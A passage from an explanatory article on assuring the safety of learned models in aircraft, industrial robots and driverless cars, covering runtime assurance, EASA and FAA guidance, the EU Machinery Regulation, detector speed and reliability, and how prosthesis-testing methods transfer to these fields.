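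The US Air Force already uses a similar system on the F-16, called the automatic ground collision avoidance system. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It monitors a human rather than a learned model, but its designers faced the same trade-off. They ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing every collision, because pilots would switch off a system that took over needlessly.

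In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues applied run-time assurance to a neural network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft as it taxis. The backup can stop an aircraft on the ground, but in the air it has to keep the aircraft flying, which requires working sensors and a verified controller for every phase of flight in which the learned model may act. The method is also harder to apply when the learned model is itself the sensor. If a network is the only means of finding the runway, the monitor needs another source of position to detect the network's errors.

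Certification normally requires developers to trace each piece of safety-critical software back to a written requirement, which they can't do for the individual weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addresses this with learning assurance, in which developers justify the training data, test the model on separate data, and check it again on the aircraft's hardware. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and in November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

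### Learned safety functions in machinery

If a learned model chooses how an industrial robot picks up a box, a mistake may make the robot drop it. Runtime assurance is easy in this case because a conventional laser scanner can still stop the arm when someone comes close. If the model itself detects people and stops the arm, it performs a safety function, and a missed detection can lead directly to an injury.

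The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, is strictest about the second use. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in. Most other machinery needs only the manufacturer's own assessment, as with a class I prosthetic hand. A manufacturer might argue that "self-evolving" doesn't cover a model that learned during development but no longer changes, although such a model can make the same mistakes as one that still does.

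The regulation also requires that such a machine stay within its defined task and range of movement, that people be able to correct it at any time, and that it record data on its safety decisions. Investigators could use these records to identify missed detections.

A detector's speed matters as much as its accuracy. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, the person must be at least 0.8 metres away when detection starts, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement. A learned detector that takes 0.3 seconds longer adds almost half a metre to that distance. But extra distance doesn't help if the detector never recognises a worker who is crouching or wearing a dark coat.

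Existing reliability figures don't cover a detector's failure to recognize a person. Many robot safety functions must fail dangerously less than once per million hours, but engineers calculate this rate mainly from component failure rates. A detector with faultless electronics could meet the target and still miss one crouching worker in a hundred. The manufacturer therefore needs to test it separately on people, clothing and lighting from factories that supplied no training data.

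### Field mileage or structured argument

The case for relying on field mileage is that it tests the whole system against events nobody thought to simulate. Outsiders can also count crashes without relying on the developer's assumptions. Waymo's injury data are more persuasive than a simulation because they come from driving among real pedestrians and drivers.

Road mileage accumulates too late to justify a vehicle's first release, and collecting it can expose the public to the risk being measured. It also provides the least evidence about the rarest harms and the newest software. Developers can build a structured argument from simulation, track tests and component checks before anyone is at risk, and use it to identify which parts need repeating after an update.

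The weakness of a safety case is that people who want a product approved can write a convincing argument for it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

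For driverless cars, it is better to use the safety argument to decide on a limited release and to state in advance which field results would disprove it. A company might predict fewer than one unnecessary hard stop per 10,000 miles and agree to withdraw any version that exceeds that rate. Assessments of an aircraft's most dangerous failures have to rely almost entirely on the argument, because no fleet will fly enough hours to measure how often they happen. Field use can provide most of the evidence about a prosthetic hand's false activations within months.

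### Method by method

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting false and missed actions separately, per hour or mile | Directly | Needless braking and a missed pedestrian do different harm, as a false activation and a missed grasp do |
| Causing faults on purpose | Directly | Engineers can cover a camera or cut a sensor signal as easily as they can lift an electrode |
| Rule of three, corrected for clustering | Directly for common harms | The mathematics is the same, but deaths and air crashes are too rare |
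| Held-out sessions and users | With changes | The test has to hold out cities, airports or factories |
| Closed-loop tests | With changes | Traffic, weather or workers replace the wearer who reacts to mistakes |
| Simulated patients | With changes | The simulator needs validated models of vehicles and people's movements |
| Output limits and fallback modes | With changes | Stopping is usually safe for a robot, sometimes for a car and never for an aircraft in flight |
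| Field trials as the main evidence before sale | Not to cars or aircraft | The worst harms are too rare to measure and too severe to risk |
| Calibration to one user | Not to cars or aircraft | They have no single user to fit |
| Relying on the user to learn the controller's faults | No | Passengers and bystanders can't correct it, and a pilot or worker may not have time |

Industrial robots are a partial exception on calibration because engineers often adjust a robot to the lighting, objects and layout of one workplace. A model can score well on the day of installation and worse after someone moves a lamp. Testing it on a later day, without retraining, is therefore as useful for these robots as it is for prostheses.
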